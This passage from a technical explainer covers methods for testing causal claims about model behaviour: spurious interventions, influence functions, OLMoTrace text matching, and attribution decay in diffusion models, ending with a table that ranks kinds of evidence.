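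The choice of method also had a large effect on which circuits were found. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits that shared only 23% of their combined components. With one of those methods, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

If removing a few heads stopped the false credits to Marsh, the researcher would therefore need to check how removing them affects answers to arithmetic and other questions. A similar test gave fairly good results in vision-language models, where removing the heads that copied false counts barely affected ordinary counting.

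### Interventions that work through a false pathway

An intervention can change a model's output exactly as predicted and still misrepresent how the model works. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this using the absurd rule that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Models don't follow this rule, yet the researchers found an intervention that made one model appear to follow it.

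A simplified example shows how. Let *a* be −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and let *b* determine the verb, which is singular when *b* is negative and plural when it is positive. The model never uses *a* to set *b*. But a search for a matching feature can define new coordinates:

$$u=a,\qquad v=b-3a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=v+3u$$

Copying *u* from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, while holding *v* fixed, changes *u* from −1 to +1, which raises *b* by 6. If *b* was −2, it becomes 4, and the verb becomes plural. The search created the link between gender and verb by choosing these coordinates.

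Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with a feature that researchers might expect a model to use. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one into the tens column. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a direction that appeared to represent this carry. When they replaced its value with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, the model's answer to 27 + 64 changed from 91 to 81. But removing the two-dimensional space that contained the direction lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random spaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%.

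The direction could control the answer, but the model evidently didn't need it. This is strong evidence against the supposed carry feature, though not proof, because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one. Researchers should therefore test whether removing a feature stops the behaviour, as well as whether adding it produces it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders and simple classifiers can find similar false pathways, but they didn't test this.

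Lindsey and colleagues report that even in their successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. But a researcher can test what caused a single error without a complete explanation. In the Marsh case, the researcher needs only enough detail for the four explanations to predict different results.

### Changing the training text

Inspecting the run can show that the model associates Marsh with the paper, but not where the association came from. To find out, a researcher could remove every passage that mentions both Marsh and the paper, train a second model on the remaining text, and ask the two models the same question. A third model, trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed, would serve as a control. It would be better to train each kind of model several times, because models trained on the same text can differ by chance. Such tests take a lot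 of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to check its conclusions by retraining.

A model can sometimes still get a fact right after researchers remove sentences that state it from the training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that support particular facts. For "Paris is the capital of France", they removed every sentence their search found that mentioned both Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, unless that name was very common. The model trained with the supporting sentences had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the model trained without them still got about 400 of those 660 right. The search may have missed some sentences, and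 a model can sometimes infer a fact from related facts.

Retraining without each passage in turn would be impossible for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. The influence of training example *z* on the model's loss for a query *q* is

$$\mathcal I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The two gradients, written with ∇, show how the losses on *q* and *z* change as the model's weights change. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. A large positive value means that removing *z* should make the model worse at *q*.

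The approximation can be close, as in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight is the average of ten numbers and equals 5. If one of the numbers is 14, the influence method estimates that removing it would lower the average by (14 − 5)/10, or 0.9. The average of the other nine is 4, so the real change is 1. The method requires training to have reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in large networks. Their *H* is also too big to compute exactly, so practical methods approximate it.

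Sindlinger and colleagues tested three such methods on facts that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not. For the Wikipedia model, on average, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, compared with 35% for a model trained on a broader collection of text. The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars".

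The other high-ranked sentences were often related to the fact. With one method, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two parts. Some of these may have contributed, so 26% may underestimate how often the method found something relevant. Others, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", look like artefacts of the calculation, which gives extra weight to a name in a very short sentence.

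Methods that use different information also tend to disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, internal activity, text embeddings or shared words, and found that agreement between methods of different types was low and depended on the task. If two methods attribute the false credit to different passages, the only way to settle which is right is to remove the passages and retrain the model.

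### Matching passages and causes

Searching for matching text is much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares an OLMo model's answer with all of the model's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens. It searches an index that sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Starting from each token in the answer, it finds the longest stretch that appears word for word in the data. A typical answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

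Many matches are only common phrases, so the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. If each token in a five-token phrase made up 1% of all text and tokens occurred independently, the phrase would appear about 460 times in 4.6 trillion tokens by chance. If each token made up only 0.01%, the expected number would be almost zero, so a match would be much more informative.

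OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story that included the line "I'm going on an adventure". The tool found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits, so the phrase was not new, but the match doesn't show that the model learned it there. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of an output or as evidence for it.

Matching can miss a real source or suggest a false one. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace joins overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool often missed the true source of longer pieces of code after variables were renamed. In the Marsh case, a search for the exact sentence would miss a passage that gives the false credit in other words. It might also find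 a web page that copied the error but had no effect on the model.

### Switching off an image model's training data

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found a way to remove a training image's influence from an image model without retraining. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026), they built a diffusion model from components trained separately on different, overlapping parts of the data. The model averages the components' predictions at each denoising step. To remove an image's influence, the researchers switch off every component trained on it and generate again from the same noise.

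Each image helps train a different combination of components. Suppose there are four components and each image trains two. If image A trains components 1 and 2, and image B trains components 1 and 3, switching off 1 and 2 removes A's influence completely, while B still has an effect through component 3. Four components allow six such pairs, enough for six images, and 22 components allow 705,432 different sets of 11. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the work, Dai and Gifford used 22 components for most models and 24 for two others.

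To measure how much an output *y* depends on any one item, they remove each item *i* in turn and compare the resulting image $y_{-i}$ with the original:

$$\text{counterfactual radius}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,y_{-i})$$

Here *d* is the distance between two images, measured from their pixels or from a network's representation of their content. An item can be one image, all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. A small radius means removing any one item barely changes the output.

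Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay. The decline roughly followed a power law, with a closer fit for pixel distance (*R*² = 0.85) than for content (*R*² = 0.59). It also occurred when they removed all of a person's or artist's images.

The ensemble itself might have caused the result, since averaging many components could make the output less sensitive to any one image. To test this, the researchers trained ordinary diffusion models on 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, then retrained them with each image left out in turn, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius was again smaller for the larger set, but both sets were tiny by current standards.

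Removing one image from a larger set also removes a smaller share of the data. The researchers therefore divided digit collections of different sizes into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so the share stayed the same. The radius still shrank as the collections grew. It also shrank in text-to-image models, and when the researchers trained models on small and large sets for the same number of passes through the data.

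In a separate test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images (only 0.4%) stayed identical in every pixel, whichever training image the researchers removed. An output can therefore be completely independent of every individual training image.

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, show a similar effect in ordinary diffusion transformers. They removed a random 40% of the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. In their published examples, the old and new models produced very similar images from the same seed.

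Visual resemblance is an unreliable sign that a training image influenced an output. Dai and Gifford matched an image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks to its closest training image, an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works left the generated image largely unchanged. For a model trained on only 1,336 artworks, removing the works of Robert Campin, the artist of the closest match, changed the generated image significantly.

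They also estimated how often such matches are wrong. If a match stays the same after they remove the matched item, that item can't have caused the resemblance. To account for matches that change for unrelated reasons, they divided the share of matches that stayed the same by the share that stayed the same when they removed a random item instead. For example, if these shares are 60% and 80%, the estimated error rate is 75%. The estimated rate rose as the training sets grew.

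### Why a mosaic may have no particular source

Attribution decay is compatible with the theory that image models assemble pictures from training patches. In the patch formula, each pixel depends on a weighted average over matching patches. If 1,000 patches match a piece of blue sky equally well, each has a weight of 0.001. Removing one changes the other weights only slightly, and if the patches are nearly identical, the pixel stays almost the same. Dai and Gifford propose this kind of redundancy as the cause of attribution decay, though they haven't tested it directly.

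An image can therefore recombine common patterns without recombining particular pictures. A close visual match isn't enough to show that a generated coat combines the sleeve of one training image with the collar of another. A researcher would need to show that removing those images from the training data changes the coat.

Unattributable outputs still depend on the training data as a whole. If two training photographs contain the same strip of sky, a generated image may change only when both are removed. Dai and Gifford removed one item at a time, so their results don't rule out tracing an image to a larger group of training items.

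Serrà and colleagues' method could help find such groups. They make the model unlearn a generated image, then measure how much worse it becomes at reconstructing each training image. They score the change relative to the size of the losses, so an increase from 0.10 to 0.20 scores 0.33, while an increase from 0.50 to 0.60 scores 0.09. Their method outperformed existing ones on three image collections.

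In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford describes the models as creative because they produce new outputs instead of copying their training data. Attribution decay is evidence that outputs are new, but not that they are valuable. A hand with seven fingers could be just as hard to trace to one photograph as a good portrait. Some outputs aren't new, since large models occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly. It is not yet known whether attribution decay occurs in language models.

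### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Unstable predictions accompany some malformed hands | Both may have another cause |
| Intervention alone | Strengthening a feature leads to refusal | Any strong push might do the same |
| Intervention with an equal-size control and a removal test | Removing the supposed carry feature barely affects addition | Other components may compensate |
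| Retraining on changed data | Adding a letter W to every image reshapes the region a network uses | Internal steps remain unknown |
| Prediction of individual outputs | The patch formula reproduces the same three-legged trousers | A rival theory may predict the same output |

This order isn't absolute, since a careful intervention is better evidence than a single retraining run that could differ by chance. Retraining ranks higher here because it can show how a mechanism arose, but only intervention can show whether the model uses it in a particular answer. A successful prediction is the strongest evidence when rival explanations predict something else. For example, an extra toe is harder to predict than a dark shape in the middle of a picture of a shoe.

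The closest equivalent in language models is the Dallas experiment, where researchers correctly predicted that swapping the features for Texas and California would change the answer to "Sacramento". A stronger test would be to predict errors the model makes without intervention. Using only the internal activity before the first token, a researcher would predict which of 100 questions about famous authors the model will answer falsely, and which title it will invent for each.
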